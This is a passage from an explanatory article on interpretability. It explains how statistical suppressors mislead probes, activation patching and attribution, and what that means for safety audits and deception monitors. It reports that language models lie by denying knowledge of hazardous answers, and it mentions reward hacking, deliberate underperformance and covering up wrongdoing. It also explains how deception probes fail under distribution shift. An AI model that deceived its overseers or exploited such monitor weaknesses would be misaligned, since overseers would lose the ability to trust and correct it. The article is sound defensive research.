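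The contrast was sharper in a version trained to recognise speakers. In its top layers, removing speaker identity left almost no variance explained, while removing the speech sounds made hardly any difference. An ordinary probe could still identify the sounds there with better than chance accuracy, even though information about them made up a negligible part of the activations.

The researchers also studied grammar in wav2vec2 and in BERT, a language model. A probe for grammatical categories might succeed just by recognising words, since many words nearly always belong to the same category. In the encoding probe, grammatical features explained some variance that word identity did not, so the ordinary probe's success was not due to word identity alone.

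An encoding probe can control only for the features that researchers include. If they leave out text probability, its contribution will be attributed to truth, as happens with a difference in means. Shen and colleagues add that a feature's apparent contribution depends partly on how many numbers describe it, so rankings of features should be treated with caution. The method also measures contributions by variance, but later layers may rely on a low-variance direction or ignore a high-variance one. Researchers have to intervene on the network to find out which directions those layers use.

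## What circuit methods report about noise-cancelling components

Whether activation patching detects a suppressor depends on which inputs a researcher compares and how the researcher measures the change. We can see why by treating the running example as a small network in which one component supplies x1, another supplies x2, and the output is x1 − 1.6·x2.

### Patching the running example

Researchers often patch between inputs that differ only in the answer, so that nothing else can explain a change in the output. In the running example, such a pair has opposite values of z but the same noise. Feature x2 consists only of noise, so it has the same value in both inputs, and patching it doesn't change the output. Patching x1 moves the output by 2, the full difference between the class averages.

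If the researcher instead picks one input at random from each class, x2 will nearly always differ between them. Patching x2 then changes the output by an average of 0.90 in absolute value. But the output rises as often as it falls, so the average signed change is again zero.

Another option is mean ablation, which replaces an activation with its average over the data. Feature x2 averages 0 in both classes, so the average outputs stay at +1 and −1, but individual outputs become noisier. Accuracy drops from 95.2% to 84.1%, as in the earlier removal test, and the mean squared difference between the output and the target rises from 0.36 to 1.

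| Intervention | Measure | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch from an input that differs only in z | Change in output | 2 | 0 |
| Patch from a random input of the other class | Average change, with signs | 2 | 0 |
| Patch from a random input of the other class | Average size of the change | 2.10 | 0.90 |
| Mean ablation | Reduction in the difference between class averages | 2 | 0 |
| Mean ablation | Accuracy lost, in points | 45.2 | 11.1 |
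| Mean ablation | Rise in squared error | 1.28 | 0.64 |

A component that scores zero on the class difference but still affects accuracy may be a suppressor. To find out which component's noise it cancels, a researcher can patch it and another component at the same time, using pairs of inputs with the same target but different noise. Patching x1 alone changes the output with a standard deviation of 1.41, and patching x2 alone gives 1.13. Patching both gives 0.85, whereas two unrelated components would give 1.81. The two components must be cancelling noise, because the target is the same in both inputs.

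A successful suppressor can also hide the source of the noise. Suppose an earlier component produces n2 and passes it to both features, adding 1.6·n2 to x1. Patching that component changes the output through x1 and by the opposite amount through x2. The two changes cancel, so the total effect is zero and the source appears irrelevant.

Researchers differ in how they patch activations. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) describes projects that replace activations with zeros, averages or values from other inputs. It argues for values from other inputs because zeros and averages may put the network in a state that no real input produces. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) points out that the circuit researchers find depends on how they divide up the network, what they intervene on and how they measure success. These choices can determine whether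 a suppressor appears in the circuit.

### Three meanings of suppression

Interpretability researchers use "suppression" for at least three things:

- A statistical suppressor, such as x2, is independent of the target and cancels noise in another component.
- An inhibitory component carries information about the target but uses it with a negative sign, for example by lowering the score of the correct answer.
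- An erasing component removes what an earlier component wrote.

Patching can distinguish an inhibitory component from a statistical suppressor. Suppose a third component adds −0.5·z to the output of the running example. Patching in its value from an input that differs only in z moves the output by 1, in the opposite direction to x1's effect, whereas patching x2 has no effect. A component that erases information can also be inhibitory or a statistical suppressor. For example, it acts as a statistical suppressor if it removes noise that would otherwise disturb the output.

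### Heads that write against the answer

The best-known examples come from transformers, the kind of network behind most language models. At each position in a text, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, and each layer reads from it and adds to it. Attention heads move information between positions. After the last layer, the network converts the residual stream into a score, or logit, for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). A higher logit means a higher probability.

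In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-2 small on unfinished sentences. In one, Mary and John go to a store and the text stops after "John gave a drink to", so the correct next word is "Mary". Their main measure was the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated name, which averaged 3.56. They patched each attention head's direct path to the output with that head's activation from a sentence containing three unrelated names.

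Patching three heads greatly reduced the logit difference. Wang and colleagues called these heads name movers because they attend to the correct name and copy it. Patching heads 10.7 and 11.10 (head 7 in layer 10 and head 10 in layer 11) increased the difference. These heads also attend to names but lower those names' logits. Wang and colleagues called them negative name movers and guessed that the heads help the model hedge against confident mistakes.

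Both heads are inhibitory, because what they write depends on which name is correct. A statistical suppressor would be much harder to find with this method. Suppose one head slightly favoured common names, and another subtracted this preference. The researchers assigned the names at random, so a common name is no more likely to be the answer than a rare one. The correcting head would raise the logit difference when the answer was the rarer name and lower it when the answer was the more common one. Its average effect on the logit difference would be zero, even if it prevented some errors.

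Their ablations would also have missed a head that corrected for differences between templates. They replaced a head's output with its average over sentences built from the same template, which would have preserved that correction.

Wang and colleagues also judged their 26-head circuit by its average logit difference, which was 87% of the full model's. A simpler circuit came even closer to the full model, although it left out the negative name movers and the backup heads, which take over when the name movers fail. A circuit can therefore do well on this measure without its inhibitory heads, and it could do equally well without a suppressor.

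### What the negative heads do in ordinary text

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) explain in *Copy Suppression* what head 10.7 does outside this task. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers may predict "love" again because it has already appeared. Head 10.7 detects that prediction, attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. When the researchers deleted everything the head does except this, 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions remained.

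The head reduces the model's average error on ordinary text, even though it works against the correct answer in Wang and colleagues' sentences. It also reduces the model's overconfidence, whereas most other attention heads increase it.

The head corrects a tendency of earlier layers to copy too much, which resembles noise cancellation. But a word that earlier layers already predict is presumably more likely than most words to come next, so the head would be giving a negative sign to a signal that is positively associated with the target. Psychometricians call this negative suppression, and it would make the head a different kind of suppressor from x2.

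Copy suppression can also make a copying head look less important than it is when a researcher ablates it. If the name movers are removed, the negative heads have less to suppress, so they lower the correct name's score by less. In one test, this accounted for 39% of the compensation by later components.

*Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) examined such interactions by removing groups of heads together. Removing the negative heads moved the model towards the correct name, and the strongest interaction was between the negative heads and the main name movers. However, a group test can miss a statistical suppressor if it measures only the average preference for the correct answer. In the running example, ablating x1 reduces the class difference by 2, ablating x2 reduces it by 0, and ablating both reduces it by 2, so there is no interaction on this measure. There is one in squared error, which rises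 by 1.28 when x1 is ablated and by 0.64 when x2 is ablated, but by only 0.64 when both are.

Other recent studies add to the evidence for inhibition. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) broke head 11.10 into smaller parts and found that the head relies on a signal from an earlier head that helps the name movers avoid the repeated name. The parts that respond to names and to female pronouns were among those with the strongest effects on the next name. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) identifies attention heads and neurons that lower the original answer when a prompt contains a negation. These components also act on a particular answer rather than cancelling unrelated noise.

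*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) offers evidence on why inhibitory heads form in models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. In each fully trained model, it found the head whose ablation most weakened the preference for the correct name over the repeated one, then traced that head back through training. Suppression of the repeated name developed after the harmful copying, which fits the idea that suppression corrects copying.

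The heads in that study make the wrong name less likely, whereas Wang and colleagues' negative heads make the correct name less likely. They are still inhibitory, because the answer depends on which name is repeated. The search used the model's preference for the correct name as its metric and averaged activations within each sentence template, so it would probably have missed a statistical suppressor too.

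### Heads that erase earlier output

Erasure can make direct logit attribution misleading, because this method converts a component's output directly into logits, as if no later component would alter it. For the input (1.5, 0.5) in the running example, it would attribute 1.5 to x1 and −0.8 to x2, the same values as integrated gradients.

Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case of erasure in GELU-4L, a four-layer language model. One head in the first layer writes to the residual stream. Six of the eight heads in the third layer write in the opposite direction and together remove about 91% of the first head's output.

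To check that the later heads were responding to the first one, the researchers removed its output from the part of their input that determines what they write. Afterwards, 91% of the first head's output remained in the residual stream, compared with 12% normally. This is good evidence that the later heads erase what they read, and don't just happen to write in the opposite direction.

Direct logit attribution credited the first head with predictions it had little to do with. For example, the model completed "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the" with "bottom", and the head's attribution score indicated that it favoured "bottom" over "top". But this score hardly changed when Janiak and colleagues replaced the head's input with unrelated text, so the head was not using the prompt to choose between the words. The erasing heads tended to have large scores with the opposite sign,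 and the correlation between their contributions and the first head's was −0.70.

These results show that later heads erase information, but not that the erasure reduces noise in the model's predictions. The network could instead be clearing space in the residual stream for other information. To show that the later heads act as suppressors, researchers would have to show that the erased information is unrelated to the target and that predictions get worse when it is left in place. The evidence also comes from one head in one small model, so it doesn't show how common erasure is.

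### How cancelling effects hide from gradients

Patching every component separately can take a lot of computation. In Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, a 1,024-token prompt produces about 2.7 billion neuron activations to test. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once by multiplying the change in each activation by the gradient of the output measure. Researchers can then patch only the components with the largest estimated effects.

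AtP\* (Kramár, Lieberum et al., 2024) describes two ways that attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate a component's effect, can miss important components. The gradient may be near zero at the original input even though a larger change would have a big effect. A component's direct effect on the output may also cancel with its indirect effect through later components.

Suppose a component's direct effect is 1.00 and its indirect effect is −0.90, for a total of 0.10. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true value, and the researcher may never test the component.

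GradDrop, their remedy for this, repeats the gradient calculation while blocking one later layer's contribution at a time, then averages the absolute values of the estimates. If the indirect effect in the example passes through a single layer, blocking that layer reveals the direct effect of 1.00. In the 12-billion-parameter model Pythia-12B, GradDrop corrected three especially large misses on one pair of prompts. In two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, as expected from cancellation. The third had no direct effect, so cancellation of this kind can't explain it.

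This cancellation is between two effects of the same component, whereas a suppressor cancels noise in another component. Both happen with the noise source described earlier, which feeds both x1 and x2. GradDrop would give that source a nonzero score, because blocking the path through x2 leaves the path through x1. Ordinary patching would then find no total effect, and the researcher would discard the source as a false positive. Discarding it is correct if the goal is to measure total effect, but it leaves out part of how the network makes its prediction.

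For x2 itself, the gradient estimate is exact because the output is linear. It therefore misses the same things as patching, and a better approximation would not help. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a second-order correction for errors caused by curvature, but the running example has none.

The choice of inputs matters more. Kramár and colleagues use one pair of inputs that keeps the format but changes "Barcelona" and "Spain" to "Beijing" and "China", and another pair made of unrelated passages. A component that corrects for format could show an effect only with the unrelated passages. Their measure, the log probability of the correct token, would help detect such a component because extra noise raises the average error even when it leaves the average output unchanged.

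### Patching a single direction

Information often lies along a direction in activation space that doesn't match any one component. Researchers can patch just the part of an activation that lies along such a direction, as they did when testing probe directions. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) warn that this can produce an interpretability illusion, in which a direction behaves as if it carried a feature although the network doesn't normally use it that way.

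Their smallest example is a network that copies its input x. It has three hidden units:

h1 = x
h2 = 0
h3 = x

The output is 2·h2 + h3, which equals x. Unit h1 carries the input but is disconnected from the output. Unit h2 could affect the output but is dormant, since it is always 0, so only h3 appears to carry the input to the output.

Suppose x is 1, and a researcher patches in the value from an input of 5 along the diagonal between h1 and h2. The patch splits the difference of 4 in h1 equally between the two units, so each rises by 2. Information from the disconnected unit, h1, has now activated the dormant one, h2, and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the researcher had patched h3.

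Makelov and colleagues also describe the illusion as a pair of effects that normally cancel. With different axes, the same network computes x − x + x, and the patch changes only one of the first two terms. Here the target signal cancels, whereas in the running example the noise cancels and the target remains. As with suppressors, the role each feature seems to play depends on how one chooses the features.

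They found a similar effect in GPT-2 small on the task with Mary and John. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns directions from interventions, to look for a direction representing the order of the names. In one multilayer perceptron (MLP), the part of a layer that processes each position separately, patching along the learned direction reduced the logit difference by 46.7%, but patching the whole MLP did not reduce it. After they removed the disconnected part of the direction, the effect fell to 13.5%.

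A direction in the residual stream did much better. Patching along it reduced the logit difference by 140.7%, reversing the average preference, and flipped 74.8% of the predictions. With the disconnected part of the direction removed, patching still reduced the logit difference by 127.5%. Makelov and colleagues considered this direction faithful to the model's computation, partly because other experiments supported it.

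In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that the test for an illusion can reject a real feature. They split the direction of h3 in the small network into a disconnected part and a remainder. Patching with the remainder moves the output from 1 to only 1.8, instead of to 5, so h3 fails the test too.

Makelov and colleagues' definition of a patch requires rescaling the remainder to unit length, which that calculation doesn't do. With rescaling, the remainder has its full effect, and the output becomes 5. But the same is true of the illusory direction, because this network's output depends on only one combination of its hidden units. Wu and colleagues' numbers are therefore open to challenge, but their conclusion that the test doesn't distinguish the two directions is right in this example.

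Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to the language-model result. Patching along the MLP direction flipped at most 4.2% of predictions, which they interpret as a failure to find meaningful structure. Makelov and colleagues argue that a shift of nearly half the logit difference still matters, since several components may contribute to one signal. The remaining disagreement is partly about what counts as an illusion. Wu and colleagues regard cancelling pathways as facts about the network, while Makelov and colleagues find it implausible that so many MLPs would contain useful pathways that cancel perfectly.

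A suppressor can create a similar ambiguity. For pairs that differ only in z, x2 resembles a dormant unit because it is the same in both inputs but can affect the output. Patching along x1 moves the output by 2. Patching along the weights (1, −1.6) also moves it by 2, as steering did earlier, but part of that effect comes from changing x2. A successful patch therefore doesn't show that every feature in the patched direction carries the target.

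A search for the largest possible effect would choose a direction 29 degrees away from x1, which moves the output by 2.89, more than replacing both features entirely. The residual-stream direction in GPT-2 small similarly had a larger effect than patching the whole residual stream, 140.7% compared with 123.6%. This shows that a learned direction can have a larger effect than the information that actually differs between the inputs, though it doesn't prove that the GPT-2 direction includes a suppressor.

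### Sparse features and negative edges

A sparse autoencoder rewrites activations as combinations of many learned features, only a few of which are usually active at once. A transcoder does something similar for the computation inside an MLP. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use transcoder features to build attribution graphs, which show how features influence one another and the output on a particular prompt. Each edge from one feature to another is

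source activation × weight

and the edges into a feature add up to its input, before the network decides whether to activate it. The method holds the model's attention patterns fixed, so the edges leave out any effect a feature has by changing where the model attends.

A negative edge therefore shows that the source lowers the target node's value on that prompt, but not why. When an 18-layer model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", features related to basketball have positive edges to "basketball" and negative edges to "football". These features carry information about the answer, so their negative edges are inhibition, not noise cancellation.

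The sign of a suppressor's edge can also change from prompt to prompt. In the running example, the edge from x2 to the output is −0.8 when x2 is 0.5 and +0.8 when x2 is −0.5. Changing x2 from 0.5 to −0.5 in the input (1.5, 0.5) raises the output from 0.7 to 2.3, as expected from the edge. This intervention confirms the edge but doesn't show whether the feature cancels noise or carries the target. A researcher would have to compare many prompts to detect noise cancellation. The edges from x1 and x2 have a correlation of −0.8 among inputs with the same target.

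Transcoder features can't have negative activations, so representing x2 would take two features, one for positive values and one for negative. At least one would be active on nearly every input. Sun and Stolfo (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, found that frequently active features in sparse autoencoders tend to form pairs pointing in opposite directions. When they removed the space these features occupy and trained new autoencoders, fewer such features appeared. This suggests that the features reflect something in the model rather than accidents of autoencoder training.

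Some of these dense features track position in the text, and others regulate how spread out the model's predictions are. Either kind could be useful without favouring a particular answer, so Sun and Stolfo's results are a reason to keep dense features in an analysis. The results don't justify labelling them suppressors, because being active on most inputs is not evidence of noise cancellation, and adjusting the model's confidence is different from subtracting noise that two features share.

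### Interference weights and noise correction

A weight between apparently unrelated features may also be useless. Networks represent more features than they have dimensions, so the connections between features have to share space. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) explain in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that this creates "interference weights", which don't help the model and may make it worse.

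A suppressor's weight can look as puzzling as an interference weight, but it improves the prediction. Removing the weight on x2 raises the squared error from 0.36 to 1, while removing an interference weight leaves the error unchanged or reduces it. An analyst who deletes weights because they seem to make no sense could remove a suppressor by mistake.

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, measured such effects in a one-layer transformer. They expanded its 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million weights between tokens, positions, features and logits. For the token "IN", the largest weight to a possible next token favoured "utions", which never followed "IN" in the training data, and this weight made the model slightly worse. But about 48% of a random sample of weights reduced the error on average, so discarding every weight that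 is hard to explain would be risky.

One feature in this model comes closer to noise cancellation than the negative heads do. It responds to line breaks, mostly in code, but its largest positive weights come from positions in the text. Position also reaches the feature through attention, and this contribution nearly cancels the direct one. When one rises by 1, the other falls by about 0.99, and a linear fit explains 91% of the variation. Someone who read only the direct weights would conclude that the feature tracks position, although position has little overall effect on it.

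The same feature's most useful weights also include inhibitory (negative) ones from spaces and similar characters, which stop it from responding when the current token isn't a line break. These weights use information about the token the feature is meant to detect, while the position weights largely offset one another.

The position weights may still not be a suppressor in the strict sense. To establish that they are, researchers would need to show that position is unrelated to what the feature helps predict, and that the model makes more errors without the cancellation. Removing the weights one at a time would be a weak test, because each applies at only one of 1,024 positions.

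Averages over many prompts can hide inhibition too. Ameisen and colleagues tried to filter out interference by multiplying each weight by a measure of how often its two features are active together. If one feature reliably switches another off, they are rarely active together, so this method shrinks the weight between them. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that it handles inhibition poorly.

No published study appears to have planted a known statistical suppressor in a network and tested circuit tools on it. The benchmarks with planted suppressors described earlier tested attribution methods. InterpBench, cited in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, provides partly synthetic transformers for evaluating interpretability tools and could be a starting point for such a test. A useful test would include both a statistical suppressor and an inhibitory component, because a tool might find both without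 distinguishing them.

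## What a suppressor does to a safety audit

Auditors usually have to judge a real model, where nobody knows in advance which features are suppressors. The harm a suppressor does depends on what the auditor wants to find out, so the same weight on a suppressor can cause a false alarm in one audit and point to a real weakness in another.

### Does the model rely on a forbidden attribute?

Fairness audits often test whether a model's decisions depend on a protected attribute such as sex or race. Haufe and colleagues warn that a high importance score for the attribute doesn't answer this question, because the model may be correcting for the attribute instead of exploiting it.

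The earlier hiring example shows how an auditor who mistakes a suppressor for discrimination can make a fair model unfair. The model subtracts 5 points from the coached group's test scores to offset the effect of coaching. Suppose that ability averages 50 in both groups with a standard deviation of 10, that the test measures it exactly apart from the coaching, and that the model accepts anyone whose corrected score is above 60. It then accepts 15.9% of each group. If an auditor sees the weight of −5, reports discrimination and has the attribute deleted, the model will accept 30.9% of the coached group and still only 15.9% of the other.

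An auditor who looks only at associations can make the opposite mistake and conclude that the model ignores group membership, because membership is unrelated to both ability and the corrected score. If the coaching later stops, the model will still subtract 5 points and will accept only 6.7% of the group that used to receive it. The model already depended on group membership during the audit, but this did no harm while the coaching lasted.

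A weight of zero on group membership isn't reassuring either. Suppose the developers train the model to predict managers' ratings, and the managers favour the coached group by 5 points. The model now needs to add 5 points for the managers' bias and subtract 5 for the coaching. These adjustments cancel, so group membership gets no weight, yet the model accepts 30.9% of one group and 15.9% of the other.

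How much the weight matters also depends on the rule the auditor is enforcing. If the rule forbids any use of the attribute, a nonzero weight is a violation whatever its purpose. If the rule requires equal treatment of equally able people, the auditor has to compare such people across groups. That comparison needs a measure of ability that neither the coaching nor the managers' bias has affected, which no attribution score can provide.

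Some developers hope to avoid these problems by choosing models that people can read directly, such as generalised additive models. These models have a separate curve for each feature and add up the curves' heights, sometimes with extra terms for pairs of features. *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2025) shows that a suppressor can have a steep curve, although people tend to assume that a feature with a steep curve is associated with the target. The best rule in the running example is already an additive model, and its curve for the suppressor, x2, is a straight line with a slope of −1.6.

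Their correction, PatternGAM, extends the pattern to such curves. It divides the covariance between the height of a feature's curve and the model's output (before any conversion to a probability) by the variance of that output. In the running example, this gives 1 for x1 and 0 for x2. It then rescales each curve according to how well the curve predicts the target by itself, which flattens a suppressor's curve and can turn a misleading curve upside down.

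Clark and colleagues applied the method to COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, and to MIMIC-IV, a collection of hospital records. Their 2026 slides show three kinds of feature from a model that predicts deaths in MIMIC-IV. The first, a classical suppressor, is uninformative about mortality. The second, a negative suppressor, is somewhat informative, but the model uses it in the opposite direction. The third predicts mortality by itself, but the full model doesn't use it.

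These cases suggest that suppression affects the kind of data auditors use. Nobody knows the correct explanation of the hospital data, so that data is weaker evidence for the method than a benchmark with planted suppressors. The corrected curves also describe associations in the existing data. In the hiring example, the curve for group membership would be flat, so auditors would get no warning of what happens when the coaching stops.

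### Which internal features represent deception?

One activation in the earlier deception probe tracks only the topic of conversation, so an auditor who labels it a deception feature raises a false alarm.

Ranking features by weight can also make an auditor miss a relevant one. In the earlier three-feature model, the suppressor ranked second, ahead of x4, a weaker feature that carries the target. An auditor with time to examine only two features would pick x1 and the suppressor. The report would then include the suppressor, which has nothing to do with deception, and leave out x4.

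AI companies already use internal features in their safety assessments. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview has a section on the model's internals, which covers destructive actions, attempts to cover up wrongdoing and the model's awareness that it is being evaluated. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of outside notes on the card, the company trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, found features such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion", and used gradient attributions to identify the causally important ones.

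Gradient attribution can rank a suppressor highly, as it does in the running example. The features' names are probably less misleading than the ranking, because researchers usually name a sparse feature after the texts that activate it, so a feature for a topic should get a name that refers to the topic. The risk is that someone then infers that a feature contributed to a deceptive act because it appears on a list of important features, when it could be there because it corrects another feature.

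The card also describes inhibiting the model's internal representations of evaluation awareness. Inhibiting a representation can show that it affects behaviour, but inhibiting a suppressor can affect behaviour too. Neither gradient attribution nor inhibition alone can test for noise cancellation.

A monitor that reads features one at a time has no weights to misinterpret, but it also can't use other features to cancel noise. *Section 4b*, from the same notes, describes an automated pipeline that identified features for reward hacking, deception, evaluation awareness and distress, and sampled transcripts during training.

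### A negative weight in a safety forecast

Safety researchers have reported a suppressor in one of their own tools. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) predict whether training a language model on a particular dataset will increase a given kind of misbehaviour, such as sycophancy. One language model inspects the dataset and writes a report, and another scores how coherently the data push towards each kind of misbehaviour. The forecast uses four inputs, including the score for the behaviour being predicted and the highest score for any behaviour.

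The two scores have a correlation of 0.97. The highest score gets a standardised weight of 2.81, and the score for the specific behaviour gets −0.79. Chen and colleagues call the second score "a textbook suppressor" and reject the literal reading of its negative weight, which is that data which coherently encourage sycophancy make it less likely.

Unlike x2, it predicts misbehaviour by itself. Its AUROC is 0.717, meaning it has a 71.7% chance of ranking a random case where the misbehaviour increased above a random one where it didn't. This is closer to what psychometricians call negative suppression.

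The score also does little to improve the forecast. When Chen and colleagues removed it and refitted the model, the AUROC on new models and datasets went from 0.797 to 0.802. Forbidding negative weights gave the same 0.802. Removing the highest score instead gave 0.809, and used alone, the highest score reached 0.688, slightly below the specific one. The refitted versions differ from the full forecaster by much less than its standard error of about 0.03, and the gap between the two scores used alone is about that size, so the test data barely indicate which of the two should get the negative weight. Chen and colleagues attribute the negative weight to collinearity, which fits the evidence better than useful noise cancellation does.

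### Which direction should be removed or steered?

Developers who find a direction for deception may want to delete it from the model's activations. Suppose x1 and x2 are two activations, z is deception, and the developers remove everything along the probe's weights, (1, −1.6). Only the component at a right angle to the weights remains, which is proportional to

1.6·x1 + x2 = 1.6·z + noise

After the deletion, the remaining noise has a standard deviation of 2.02, and a new probe could still detect deception with 78.6% accuracy. A test with the original probe would wrongly suggest that the deletion worked, because that probe now outputs zero for every input. Removing the difference-in-means direction, (1, 0), would instead leave only x2, from which no probe could do better than chance.

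Deleting the weight direction also alters the suppressor. The second activation becomes

0.45·x1 + 0.28·x2

Before the edit, the second activation contained no information about deception, and now it does. Any later component that reads this activation to find the topic will also receive some of the deception signal. An auditor who examines only the edited model may conclude that the activation represented deception all along.

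Steering can cause a similar false alarm. Lowering x2 by 1 raises x1 − 1.6·x2 by 1.6, and the two classes are only 2 apart. If the later layers use this combination, changing the topic activation can make the model behave as if z were different. An auditor might then call x2 a deception direction and ask the developers to set it to zero, which would only make the model's output noisier.

The difference in means is safe in the running example only because the classes differ in nothing except z. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz et al., 2026) built directions from the difference between a model's average activations when it played deceptive characters and when it played honest ones. In a small test, steering with such directions made a model disclose a hidden fact less often. But for lies in which a model denies knowing something, the directions mainly tracked the wording of the denial.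 A direction for refusing to answer might have had the same effect on disclosure, so the steering result doesn't show that the directions represent deception.

### Will the monitor hold up in deployment?

A monitor that uses a suppressor depends on the two features continuing to share noise. In the deception example, this could fail if new topics of conversation affect x2 without affecting x1. If c is the correlation between the noises and their standard deviations stay the same, the rule x1 − 1.6·x2 leaves noise with a variance of

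1 − 1.6c + 0.64 = 1.64 − 1.6c

| Noise correlation | Variance of leftover noise | Accuracy of x1 − 1.6·x2 | Accuracy of x1 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (training) | 0.36 | 95.2% | 84.1% |
| 0.6 | 0.68 | 88.7% | 84.1% |
| 0.4 | 1.00 | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 0.2 | 1.32 | 80.8% | 84.1% |
| 0 | 1.64 | 78.3% | 84.1% |
| −0.8 | 2.92 | 72.1% | 84.1% |

The suppressor, x2, helps the monitor only while the correlation stays above 0.4, half its value in training, and makes the monitor worse below that. The threshold is half the training correlation for any optimal rule of this kind. A change in scale can also reduce accuracy. If the correlation stays at 0.8 but the standard deviation of x2 doubles, the rule subtracts too much and accuracy falls to 84.1%.

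The effect can be larger when a monitor must keep false alarms rare. Suppose the developers set a threshold that flags 1% of honest outputs and 84% of deceptive ones under training conditions. If the noise correlation then falls to zero, the same threshold flags 14% of honest outputs and 68% of deceptive ones.

Because x2 is unrelated to deception, an auditor might dismiss it as harmless or have it removed. An auditor who dismisses it and tests the monitor only on data like the training data will miss the monitor's dependence on x2. Removing x2 will lose most of the monitor's value if conditions don't change, because x1 alone catches only 37% of deceptive outputs at the 1% threshold.

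Developers can watch for this failure without collecting examples of deception. If nearly all outputs in deployment are honest, the variance of the monitor's scores should be close to that of the leftover noise. A rise from 0.36 towards 1.64 would be a warning. Other sources of noise could also cause a rise, so developers should check whether the scores would vary less without x2.

### Evidence from deception probes

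Real deception probes often fail on unfamiliar data. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained a well-known probe by giving a model true statements with instructions to be honest or dishonest. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports that this probe scored above 0.96 AUROC on tests of concealed insider trading and deliberate underperformance, but sometimes flagged completely honest replies.

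Natarajan and colleagues trained a probe with the same default instructions on Gemma 2 9B and tested it on ten deception datasets. Its average AUROC was 0.689. Using a small validation set to choose the single best probe from many alternatives raised this to 0.721. Choosing a separate probe for each dataset, from a set aimed at particular kinds of deception, gave 0.797, which is an upper limit because they chose those probes after seeing the results.

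Information about deception was clearly present in the activations. Probes trained on part of a dataset and tested on the rest scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. The running example can behave the same way. If the noise correlation changed from 0.8 to −0.8, the old rule would be right 72.1% of the time, and a newly trained rule would again be right 95.2% of the time. But the same result would appear if different kinds of deception were represented along different directions, which is closer to the explanation Natarajan and colleagues prefer.

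Al Zami and colleagues studied probes on Liars' Bench, a collection of lies that language models produced. In its hardest dataset, models deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions, although they have been shown to know them. For Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the benchmark's probe had an AUROC of 0.12 on this dataset, so it usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive than lies.

A probe trained the same way on the model's middle layer ranked the lies well but caught none of them at a threshold that flagged 1% of answers to ordinary instructions. A shift in a suppressor's average could cause this. In the running example, raising x2 by 1 in every input would leave the ranking unchanged, but the monitor would catch 5% of deceptive outputs instead of 84%. Any other shift that lowered all the scores would have the same effect.

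In this dataset, checking whether a reply denies knowledge detects lies with an AUROC of 0.916, without using activations. To control for wording, Al Zami and colleagues compared 78 lies with 112 honest answers, all consisting of exactly the same sentence, "I do not know the answer." On these Llama replies, the middle-layer directions based on deceptive and honest characters did no better than random directions might.

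They also built a direction for knowledge by comparing questions the model could answer with questions nobody could answer, each followed by the same scripted denial. This direction separated lies from honest replies with the same wording on three of the four models tested, though only narrowly on one of the three. The improvement came from holding the wording fixed during training, so that the direction couldn't depend on it.

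These studies show that deception probes are fragile, but we can't tell from them whether suppressors caused the failures, because neither study measured whether the probes were cancelling noise or whether the noise had changed between datasets.

The below-chance results count against the simplest version of that explanation. A change in noise correlation can make x1 − 1.6·x2 less accurate, but its output is still z plus noise, so deceptive cases still score higher on average. The ranking would reverse only if x2 became associated with deception. With x1 unchanged, x2 would have to average more than 1.25 higher in deceptive cases than in honest ones. Al Zami and colleagues cite earlier studies in which probes reversed because something correlated with the label in training had the opposite correlation in the test data.

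A direct test would compare how the activations vary within each class in the two datasets. If lost noise cancellation is the cause, the probe's scores should vary more among honest replies in the new dataset, and removing the suspected suppressor should reduce that variation.

### A sequence of checks

No single measurement identifies a suppressor, but several together can rule out most alternatives. The table shows the results to expect from a model that cancels noise well. The inhibitory component carries the target but pushes the output in the wrong direction. The unused copy is like x3, which duplicates the model's output.

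| Check | Target-carrying feature | Suppressor | Inhibitory component | Unused copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it predict the target alone? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Does adding it improve predictions on new data? | Yes | Yes | Depends on the other features | No |
| Pattern | Nonzero | Zero | Nonzero | Nonzero |
| Average contribution in each class | Favours the correct class | Same in both classes | Favours the wrong class | None |
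| Effect of swapping in its value from an input that differs only in the target | Towards the new class | None | Away from the new class | None |
| Effect of swapping in its value from a random input of the same class | Varies | Varies, averaging zero | Depends on its noise | None |

To check whether a feature is associated with the target on its own, the auditor trains a model on that feature alone and tests it on new data. The model should be flexible enough to detect differences in spread as well as in averages. Failing to find an association in a small sample is weak evidence that none exists. With 100 examples, the standard error of a correlation near zero is about 0.1, and with 10,000 it is about 0.01. When the auditor tests many features, false positives become common. Among 4,096 activations unrelated to the target, about 205 will appear to be associated with it at the usual 5% significance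 level.

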